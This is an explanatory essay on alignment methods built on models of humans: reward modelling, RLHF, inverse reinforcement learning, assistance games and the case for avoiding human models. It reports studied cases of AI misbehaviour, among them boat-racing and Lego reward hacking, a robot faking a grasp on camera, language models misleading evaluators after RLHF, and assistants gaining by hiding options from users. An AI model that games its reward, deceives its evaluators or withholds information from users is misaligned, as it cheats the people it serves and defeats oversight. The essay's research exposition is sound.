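# Alignment methods that depend on models of humans, and what remains without them

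## What a human model is, and where alignment methods contain one

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the central problem as how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Most of the well-known proposed solutions put a human model into the agent or the process that trains it. A human model is a representation of people that predicts what they prefer, how they will judge a result, or what they will do. Some researchers think human models carry risks of their own, and would like at least some powerful systems to contain as little information about people as possible.

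### Why designers stopped writing rewards by hand

Human models came into AI training because of a practical difficulty with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and takes an action, such as a keystroke or a motor movement. A reward function assigns a number to situations or actions. The agent's policy determines what it does in each situation. In Leike and colleagues' formal version, a policy maps the whole history of actions and observations to a probability distribution over the next action. Training gradually changes the policy to make the total reward as large as possible, usually counting later rewards somewhat less. The designer's intentions reach the agent mostly through the reward numbers.

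This method suits board games, where somebody wins and somebody loses, but not household chores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear which function. Designers then pick something they can measure and hope that it correlates with what they want.

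A reward function often tracks what its designers want, but sometimes it fails badly. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it, and the researchers assumed that points would track racing well enough. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's underside, so the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it.

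More careful wording would have prevented both results, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that better training algorithms require more care because they can find intricate loopholes that weaker ones would miss. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) calls a stand-in reward unhackable if raising the agent's expected score on it can never lower the expected score on the true reward. The paper proves that, across the set of all policies, including those that choose partly at random, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, meaning that it gives every policy the same score. Useful unhackable pairs do exist if the designer limits the agent to a finite set of policies. The theorem rules out a stand-in that is both informative and safe against every policy an agent might find, but it doesn't show that every stand-in will go wrong in practice.

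The problem also occurs in language models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, starts from a 2025 finding by the AI company Anthropic that language models that learned to game their rewards on coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated settings.

People can often recognise success that they can't write down, and designers began to use this. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an account of the same work as the paper by Christiano and colleagues, compares two ways to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Writing the reward by hand took two hours, and the resulting formula, backward roll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × motor activity + 0.05 × backward slide), produced an inelegant flip. The second method showed a person pairs of short video clips and asked which looked more like a backflip. About 900 of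 these judgments, which took less than an hour of the person's time, produced a better-looking flip. The program used the judgments to fit a reward model, a network trained to predict how people would rate or rank outputs, and the agent then learned to maximise the reward that this model predicted.

Leike and colleagues say this approach assumes that people's intentions can be learned accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing the right behaviour. They admit exceptions to the second assumption, since a yes-or-no answer can be as hard to check as to work out unless the system also gives an explanation that the user can evaluate.

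### What the term covers

A human model is any representation, explicit or learned, that lets a system predict human preferences, judgments or behaviour. A reward model is the plainest case. The definition comes from *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It covers any model that draws on expressions of human values (what people say they want, what they do, what they approve of) or on the real-world processes that produce those expressions. It also covers models built to imitate other parts of human thinking or behaviour, even if they aren't meant to capture preferences.

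Their worry rests on a distinction between what people actually want and the procedures for finding out. People's actual preferences are what they would want on reflection, which they may not fully know. Evaluation procedures use substitutes, such as approval or ratings, that reflect what looks good to someone with limited information and time. Human models predict these substitutes. A model could predict every yes-or-no approval correctly and still be wrong about what people want, because people approve of things they would reject if they knew more, and because, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) notes, their judgment has biases that advanced systems may learn to exploit.

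In a small example from the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot had to grasp an object while a person judged it on video. It moved its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the scene that helped the evaluator see depth, but the fix depended on someone noticing the problem.

Kumar and Garrabrant name five research programmes whose basic setup includes human modelling. In value learning, the broadest of the five, the system infers what people value from evidence about them and acts on the result. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and a robot play a game in which both try to maximise the human's reward function, which the robot has to work out. Recursive reward modelling uses agents trained on people's feedback to help those people judge the next, more capable agent. *Supervising strong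 learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for hard problems out of solutions to easier parts of them; in the usual version, a person splits the problems and combines the solutions. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue over a question while a human judges which gave the most true and useful information.

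Each of these designs includes a role for a person, though a person does not always fill it. The first debate experiment used an image classifier as the judge, and Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested amplification on algorithmic problems. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that some of the technical results may carry over when a purely algorithmic source of feedback replaces the person.

### Where information about people gets in

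Information about people can enter a system through its training data, the feedback or objective that steers it, and the task itself. A designer who closes only one of these routes, such as human feedback, leaves the others open.

A system can acquire a human model from its training data without anyone deciding to give it one. A language model trained to predict text learns a great deal about how people think, argue and choose before any rater scores its answers, because people wrote the text. Kumar and Garrabrant expect far less human modelling from a system trained in a computer-generated virtual environment. A Go program that learns only by playing against itself contains about as little human modelling as any current example.

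How much information about people a feedback signal carries depends largely on what it measures. Outcome feedback depends only on the result a system produces, such as whether a program ran or a predicted structure matched the measured one. Process feedback depends on how the system reached its result, such as whether each step of its reasoning was sound. Outcome feedback can be nearly free of information about people if the outcome has a definite test. But nobody has a complete, person-independent rule for good reasoning, so people who score the steps apply their own sense of it, and the system learns that from their scores. Without process feedback, training favors any way of reasoning that gets results, and may settle on one that no overseer (the person or group who judges, corrects or shuts down the system) anticipated or can follow.

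The task can involve people even when the data and the feedback do not. A sales or marketing system has to predict customers' behavior, and a system that designs public transport has to take some account of passengers. Kumar and Garrabrant observe that even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever designed it, particularly if the puzzle is a human problem in disguise.

Researchers disagree about how much weight each route deserves. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, argued to Garrabrant in February 2021 that human modelling is a matter of degree, and that treating it as yes-or-no leads to mistakes, because any system needs some information about preferences to do anything people like. He thought the amount of human modelling depends mainly on the task and less on the source of the feedback, so amplification could train a very capable physics system that contains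 little information about people. Garrabrant replied that the humans in amplification oversee the process as well as contributing physics, and that this oversight brings much of the richness of human judgment into the system whatever the subject. Shah largely agreed for technical tasks, where feedback on the process could multiply the amount of human information, but thought it would add almost none for marketing.

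Given that exchange, "human-model-free" is a matter of degree. It describes a system designed to contain as little information as possible about how people think, choose and judge. This is in tension with the 2019 essay, which treats human modelling as an all-or-nothing choice to make early, on the grounds that a designer should either do it very well or not do it at all. Both can be right if degree applies to what a system ends up containing and the all-or-nothing choice applies to what its designers aim for. But a designer who aims for no human modelling will still get some, so the case for avoiding human models has to hold even when avoidance is incomplete.

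### Why anyone would avoid human models

Kumar and Garrabrant build their main argument around an imagined city that needs a mass transit system. Its planners have a powerful AI system and are fairly confident, though not certain, that it is safe. They run it in isolation on data from a made-up city, then on stranger made-up cities to test whether it still works. It produces sensible-looking designs, with metrics and supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant ask whether the planners should now run it on the real city and build what it proposes.

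Whether a design that impresses the planners is likely to be good depends on how the system learned to produce designs that look good. If it learned about transit and contains little information about people, the design is probably good, because the system was never trained to impress the planners. A system trained on human approval has practiced passing the same test the planners apply. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all candidate designs are good, and that 90 percent of good designs and 10 percent of bad ones pass inspection. A design that passes then has a 90 percent chance of being good. If the system has learned to make bad designs look good, so that 80 percent of them pass, that chance falls to about 53 percent. This is barely above the 50 percent chance before inspection, even though the planners inspect just as carefully.

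In Kumar and Garrabrant's terms, the planners have lost an independent audit. They compare it with an exam. If a student studies past papers instead of the material, the score becomes a worse measure of how well the student knows the material as it rises. Avoiding human models doesn't fully restore the independence. If the planners reject a flawed design, repair the system and try again, they are also selecting for systems whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant reply that this pressure is weaker because it acts once per round of repairs, while training on approval applies it throughout.

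Experiments are needed to settle whether approval training has this effect, and the best-known one is in doubt. *When Your AIs Deceive You* states that training on human feedback can encourage a system to do bad things that look better to evaluators than they are. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported this effect after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across three setups while correctness barely changed, and evaluators' error rate on one question-answering task rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent.

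Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, then examined the code. The questions were about long stories, but the reward model never saw the stories, and the language model saw them cut so short that in roughly 87 percent of cases it couldn't have worked out the answer. After they fixed both faults and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. They reran only one of the settings, without human evaluators. They also accept that the incentive to mislead is real and has shown up in commercial systems tuned on user feedback. So the audit argument is strongest where the evaluator can't see enough to tell good from bad and the system can't easily be right. Where being right is the easier way to win approval, fitting a system to approval may do little harm. Transit design for a real city,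 with consequences decades away, looks more like the first case.

By 2021 Garrabrant thought the essay had left out the best reason for avoiding human models. If overseers learn to look inside a system and tell roughly what it is thinking about, they might be able to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people. Telling honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones looks much harder, since both use the same knowledge of what people notice, believe and overlook. Overseers might therefore be able to enforce a rule against modelling people at all, but may not be able to enforce a rule against manipulation on a system that models people constantly. Shah agreed with the direction of the argument but was far more hopeful about oversight in general. Garrabrant did not claim that a system without human models was safer overall. It would have to learn to reason with less human guidance,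 which makes its reasoning harder to understand, and he thought nobody could yet weigh this different kind of risk against the risk of manipulation.

The 2019 essay gives four further reasons for caution about human models. A programming error is worse in a system that encodes human values, because a flipped sign would make it pursue what people most want to avoid. Such a system also values things that outsiders could threaten. Detailed simulations of people might themselves be able to suffer, and predicting agents may create agent-like parts inside the predictor.

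However, alignment methods include a human model so that the system can work out what to do in cases where nobody could write the instructions down. A system without one may be safe mainly because it has no known use. The case for avoiding human models therefore has to be made separately for each method, based on what the human model contributes and what else could supply it.

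## Learning goals from observed behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with what someone did and infers a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and learns a policy. The person does not have to write down their goal or rate anything. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the problem in 2000, and researchers have since used IRL to study animal behaviour and to teach machines from demonstrations.

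Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that how accurate an inferred reward has to be depends on its use. If an engineer only wants a machine to copy a skill, the reward can be wrong as long as the machine copies the skill well. But if the machine has to find out what a person wants and then pursue it in ways that person never tried, a wrong reward defeats the purpose. Alignment researchers mostly care about the second use.

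### From a policy to a reward function

An IRL algorithm needs a person's policy and a behavioural model, which is the assumed link between what the person wants and what they do. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, define this model as a function from reward functions to policies. The algorithm inverts this function, searching for reward functions that would have produced the observed policy.

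The simplest behavioural model is optimality, which assumes that people always take the best available action. A more forgiving one is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people make mistakes but make costly ones less often:

P(a) ∝ exp(β Q(a))

Here P(a) is the probability of taking action a, and Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect if they take a and then act as well as possible. β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows their choices get closer to optimal.

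Suppose someone picks tea over coffee 73 percent of the time. Under the Boltzmann model, the ratio of the two probabilities equals exp(β × gap), where the gap is the value of tea minus the value of coffee. The gap is therefore ln(0.73/0.27)/β, or about 0.99/β. With β = 1, the gap is about 1.0. With β = 5, which describes a more careful chooser, it is about 0.2. Under the optimality model, someone who sometimes picks each drink must value them equally, so the gap is zero. The same choices therefore lead to different estimates of the gap, depending on the human model.

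If β is wrong by the same factor everywhere, the ranking of the options doesn't change, and an assistant that only has to fetch a drink still brings tea. The error matters when the assistant has to weigh one kind of choice against another and β differs between them. For example, someone might choose drinks absent-mindedly but choose trains carefully. An assistant that applied the low β from the drink choices to both would overstate how much the choice of train matters to them.

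### Why watching more does not settle it

If β is −1, the gap becomes −0.99, which means that the person prefers coffee and tends to pick the wrong drink. This reading is absurd, but it predicts the choices exactly as well as the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem is general.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) models a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. The paper's first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the pair compatible with the policy.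 This is true because one possible planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives. An observer therefore can't learn anything about R from the policy without making assumptions about p.

Acting on a guess about the reward function could go very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues (2017) about regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best achievable reward. For any policy, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

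Researchers usually get around results of this kind with Occam's razor, a preference for simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. They found that some useless explanations are among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing and the planner produces the observed behaviour anyway. In another, the person wants, at each moment, only to do what they actually do. In a third, the person hates everything they do and always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

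Applying p to R in any compatible pair produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. These three explanations score well because a programmer who has the policy needs only a few more lines to write any of them.

The same measure doesn't distinguish a person's goals from their opposites. We can take the planner p and reward R that a sensible observer would endorse, reverse the sign of R, and replace p with a planner that reverses the sign of its input before planning. The two reversals cancel, so the new pair produces the same behaviour, and its program is barely longer.

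Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the useless ones. Its planner would have to specify, for instance, how far irrelevant numbers shift what people will pay, and why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, both across cultures and with their own earlier answers, so the policy alone can't determine what is rational. However, program length depends on the programming language, and somebody could contrive a language in which the sensible pair is shortest. The theorems hold for languages that express basic operations, such as reversing a sign, in short programs.

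More observation doesn't help, because the theorems already assume that the observer knows the person's policy perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Inverse reinforcement learning also has a milder ambiguity, in which several reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. An observer can often reduce this ambiguity by watching the person in more environments.

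The observer lacks a normative assumption, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for a claim about people's goals or reasoning that can't be learned from observation. Even a small one, such as "people pick the better drink more often than the worse one", is enough to rule out a negative β. People judge each other's motives all the time and often agree, so they must already share many such assumptions.

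Even someone who could look inside a person's head would need assumptions to infer that person's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand against Bob and decides to call. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, based on his confident play, that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same move. Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure could tell which goal she had, but only if they already knew which parts of it represented the cards and which represented Bob's behaviour.

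### How much error the behavioural model can contain

In practice, designers make assumptions about how preferences lead to behaviour, and these are always somewhat wrong, since a complete account would have to answer many of the main questions of psychology. So it matters whether a nearly correct behavioural model gives a nearly correct reward. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate of Oxford University have studied this in a series of papers.

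*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contains their positive result, which is that the Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds of error and still produces a reward function with the right optimal policies. The optimality model tolerates no error. The tea drinker helps explain why the Boltzmann model is more robust. The model infers a higher reward for tea as long as the person picks the better drink more often, whether β is 1 or 5, and even if the true choice probabilities don't follow the formula.

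Skalse and Abate also show a negative result, that the standard models are not robust to a wrong discount rate, which sets how much less a later reward counts, or to wrong assumptions about what actions lead to. Assuming the wrong form of discounting also causes problems. Most IRL work assumes exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t for some fixed γ, but experiments suggest that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, which divides the reward by 1 + kt.

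Skalse and Abate give the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits that follow have a reward of 30. With k = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile at the start, with a value of −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising no longer looks worthwhile, because its value is now −16 + 30/2 = −1. Someone who reconsiders at each step therefore buys the membership but doesn't exercise.

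Exponential discounting never produces such a reversal. An observer who assumes that the person discounts exponentially and acts optimally must conclude that buying a membership and going home is at least as good for them as going home without one. But at the start, the person ranked buying a membership and going home as the worst of the three plans. An assistant acting on the observer's conclusion might renew the membership every year.

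The same paper proves that when people discount non-exponentially, IRL generally can't recover enough of the reward function to identify the optimal policy, even if it assumes the right form of discounting.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then concluded that very mild errors in the behavioural model can make the inferred reward very different from the true one. This is compatible with the positive result because the kind of error matters more than its size. A small mistake about how people weigh the future may do harm, even though a fivefold mistake in β can be harmless. In experiments, Chan and colleagues (2021) also found large errors in the inferred reward, but these shrank as the behavioural model improved, which is somewhat encouraging for practical use.

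### Making the person a player

IRL treats the person as someone to watch from outside. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two faults in this approach. First, a robot that adopted the reward function of the coffee drinker it was watching would want coffee for itself. Second, a person who knows that a robot is watching will often teach, perhaps by explaining the steps or showing where the spare supplies are. Teaching is an inefficient way to make coffee, so it violates IRL's usual assumption that the observed behaviour is efficient.

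Their remedy was what researchers now usually call an assistance game, in which a human and a robot both try to maximise the human's reward. Only the human knows the reward's parameters, θ, but both players know the probability distribution θ was drawn from. At each step, both see the state of the world and what the other does. Because the robot doesn't know θ, it has a reason to watch the human and ask questions. In a later variant called the off-switch game, it sometimes also has a reason to let the human turn it off.

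A small example shows how teaching arises. The human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A human who ignores how the robot will respond makes two staples, worth 1.02 in total, and the robot then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. A human who makes one of each gets 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

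The lesson works only if the robot has the right model of the human. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), as in assistance games generally, the robot's update after seeing an action depends on the human's entire policy, including what the human would have done if they had wanted something else. When the human makes two staples, the robot can infer that θ is below 0.5 if the human is ignoring the robot, and below 41/92 (about 0.446) if the human is teaching optimally.

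Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The robot learned more from demonstrations chosen to teach than from ones that maximised reward. They also varied how rational the robot expected the human to be, using a parameter similar to β, and results were best at intermediate values. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from watching, and one that expects perfection learns little because many different reward functions lead to the same perfect path.

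*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve these games and relaxes the assumption that the human is rational. This allows a wider choice of human models, but the robot still needs some description of how the human responds. The best joint solution also still assumes that both players follow an agreed strategy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that this is a practical difficulty, because nobody can program a person to follow one.

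### An assistance game with 10^400 goals

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny settings, typically with ten or fewer possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in the block-building video game Minecraft. A human builds a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells while an assistant, which can't see the plan, tries to help. There are more than 10^400 possible plans. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed, and lose a point for each one incorrectly placed or removed.

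PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by stopping the human from building.

The AssistanceZero algorithm separates prediction from action. One neural network estimates what the finished house will look like and what the human will do next. A search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible moves. In tests with a simulated human, the assistant built 27 percent of the house and cut the human's placing and breaking actions from 200 to 158.

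Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight versions of the simulated human. They recorded five people over 18 building sessions and measured how well each version predicted real people's actions, using a score on which lower is better. They also compared building speed. The table shows one version of each main type, working alone.

| Simulated human | Prediction error | House finished after 5 minutes |
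|---|---|---|
| Trained only to maximise reward (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% |
| Trained only to imitate people | 1.89 | 17% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 44% |
| Real people | – | 42% |

The version that only maximised reward built far too fast and predicted people badly. The version that only imitated people predicted them best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. The version that combined imitation with planning matched people on both measures, and the researchers used it to train the final assistant.

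In simulation, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 26 percent of the house. An assistant trained to predict human actions, much as code-completion tools are, built 2.3 percent, and one further trained to imitate an expert helper built 2.9 percent. Real participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the other wrong blocks. The researchers did not compare it with full training on human feedback, which they judged hard to apply to this game.

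This is good evidence that assistance games can work at scale, but the experiment avoids the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. The researchers showed each participant a transparent blueprint of a house to build, so they knew the goal behind every recorded action and could learn how people act on a goal without having to guess the goal as well. The normative assumption was that participants were trying to build that house. This is very reasonable in Minecraft, but outside the laboratory nobody has a blueprint of what a person wants from their career or their city.

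### How errors about people turn into bad advice

An assistant that shares a person's goals exactly may still have reason to hide things from them. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which neither the human nor the assistant sees everything. It defines an action as interfering with observations if another action would have had the same effects and reward but given the human more information.

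They found three incentives for an assistant to interfere with what a person sees, two of which arise when communication is limited. An assistant that knows which versions of a software package will work, but cannot say so, can help by hiding the others from the list. An assistant that needs to learn which of two kinds of machine a person prefers may show both as available when only one is. In theory, two-way communication removes both incentives, though in practice it takes people time and can be misunderstood.

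The third comes from human error. Suppose that one of two command settings is better, by either 1 or 7 units, and that the assistant can show the user a full manual or a short summary. The manual gives the exact difference, while the summary shows only which setting is better, so a user who sees the summary expects a difference of 4. A Boltzmann-rational user with β = 1 who knows the difference is 1 chooses correctly only 73 percent of the time, like the tea drinker. The average result is about 3.86 units with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, so the assistant does slightly better by withholding the manual.

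This conclusion depends on β. In a simulation with five products, Emmons and colleagues let an assistant hide some of them from a human chooser. When the human chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four, which amounts to making the choice for them. When the human was more rational, hiding that many wasted too much of what the human knew. An assistant that underestimates people's rationality will therefore hide too much from them, even if it knows their goals exactly. In 2017, Armstrong and Mindermann had drawn the harsher conclusion that a system maximising an imperfectly rational person's reward can gain by taking decisions away from them.

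A behavioural model can also fail when people make no mistakes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that assumes she enjoys them will cook more vegetables, but if she dislikes them, a healthier ice cream would suit her better.

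They show how serious this confusion can be in a world with three states. The agent usually waits in a common state, which gives no reward, and on each step has a small chance ε of moving to an intermediate state, where the reward is −1 per step. It can stay there for any number of steps or go on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the start.

With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent with the correct reward function keeps going round and averages about 0.19 units per step. Suppose the learned reward function gives the intermediate state +1 instead of −1, because people are pleased to see the agent get there. Staying put then appears to earn 1 unit per step, and going round about 0.21. The agent stays in the intermediate state forever and loses 1 unit per step, the worst average possible in this world.

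Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of this kind has the same result if M is large enough and ε small enough. They also show that the confusion can arise because people often judge behaviour by where it seems to be heading, while the standard learning method assumes they judge it only by the reward collected so far. In the simplest version of their model, the learned reward measures only how promising each state is.

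The theorem covers only the three-state world, and the paper acknowledges that its exact definition of the confusion probably won't hold in real settings. But it cites a real case from 2018, in which an agent with a learned reward function had to climb a ladder on its way to a key in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent reached the top rung and stayed there.

### What remains without a behavioural model

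Without a behavioural model, inverse reinforcement learning can't infer what reward function a person is pursuing, because every reward function fits every policy. Methods that infer preferences from how people have arranged their surroundings face a similar problem, because they too must assume how people act on what they want.

Designers can learn the behavioural model from data instead of assuming it, but the result is still a human model, and the difficulty becomes how to learn it. If they learn the model and the reward together from the same behaviour, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems apply again. If they learn the model first, they need cases in which they already know the person's goal, as Laidlaw and colleagues did with their blueprints.

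Imitation comes closer than reward inference to working without a model of humans, because a system that copies a person's policy needs no reward function and no theory of why people act as they do. But the copied policy predicts the person's behaviour, including their mistakes, so it is itself a human model. Imitation also gives the system no way to do better than the person it copies, and doing better is one of the main reasons to infer a reward function.

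The Minecraft experiments suggest that an agent without a human model can still pursue a goal it is given. PPO failed as an assistant but built houses easily when it had the plan. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that in a programming version of the game, the hidden goal could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass. The assistant would still need a model of the user to work out what those tests require. If it received the tests directly, it would need no human model, but somebody would have to write them.

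## Learning goals from human comparisons and ratings

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goal from whatever they do. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gives people the narrower task of comparing a system's outputs. A comparison is still behaviour, so RLHF also needs a behavioural model. But this model only has to describe how someone chooses between two answers, which is much simpler than how someone manages a household or a career.

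### From comparisons to a policy

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, into the InstructGPT models. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to a set of prompts. They then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, which produced the starting policy, usually written π_ref.

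The model then wrote several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking contained between 6 and 36 pairs.

Next, the researchers fitted a reward model to these pairs. It takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs a number, r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry formula, published by two statisticians in 1952, turns two of these numbers into the probability that a person prefers the first response:

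P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1 as z grows. This is the Boltzmann model of human choice again, with two options and the reliability parameter set to 1. For each pair, training reduces −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response that won and y_l is the one that lost. This quantity is small when the winner scores well above the loser. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to every response's score doesn't change it.

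In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term penalizes the new policy for differing from the starting policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the new policy's responses, and it is zero when the two policies are the same. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. Here β sets the strength of the penalty, not how reliably people choose.

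This problem has an exact solution, which training only approximates:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. Suppose the starting policy is equally likely to give response A or response B, and A's reward is higher by 1. With β = 1, the best policy gives A 73 percent of the time. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the odds in favour of A are e^10, or about 22,000 to 1.

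### A model of the annotators

The reward model predicts the choices of particular people. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. In a separate test, reward models did about as well, predicting 72.4 percent of the choices made by labelers whose data they had trained on and 69.6 percent of those made by other labelers. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligns a model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than any broader notion of human values.

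People other than the annotators also shape the reward model, because it usually starts as a language model already trained on human text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) discusses two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variations of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues found similar differences across ten leading reward models and traced them to the underlying language models as they were before any preference training.

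### What a reward gap leaves out

Suppose that a group of annotators compares responses A and B, and each annotator chooses A 73 percent of the time. The fitted reward gap is about 1, as it was for the tea drinker. In a second group, 73 percent of annotators always prefer A and 27 percent always prefer B. An annotator drawn at random from this group also chooses A 73 percent of the time, so the gap is again about 1.

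These two crowds call for different behaviour. A system that always gives response A suits everyone in the first crowd reasonably well. In the second, it always gives more than a quarter of people the answer they don't want, and the comparisons don't show how much those people mind. There could also be a third crowd, in which 46 percent always prefer A and the other 54 percent have no opinion and pick at random. Half of the random picks are A, so A again gets 73 percent.

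The reward model can't distinguish these crowds because its training data doesn't record who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This helps the majority slightly but seriously harms the students who need the grant.

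Real people also answer questions on which they have no settled view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite decades of survey research on this. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. They accept that people often have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and they think it can be reasonable to train on a genuine weak preference, such as choosing A in 75 percent of contexts. But random answers produce the same kind of data as a weak preference.

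Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't solve this. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that when annotators have different preferences, their pairwise choices aren't enough to identify the mix, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three responses. Ouyang and colleagues collected such rankings but trained their reward model on pairs taken from them. Developers can also collect other information by asking the same person the same question twice or recording who gave each answer.

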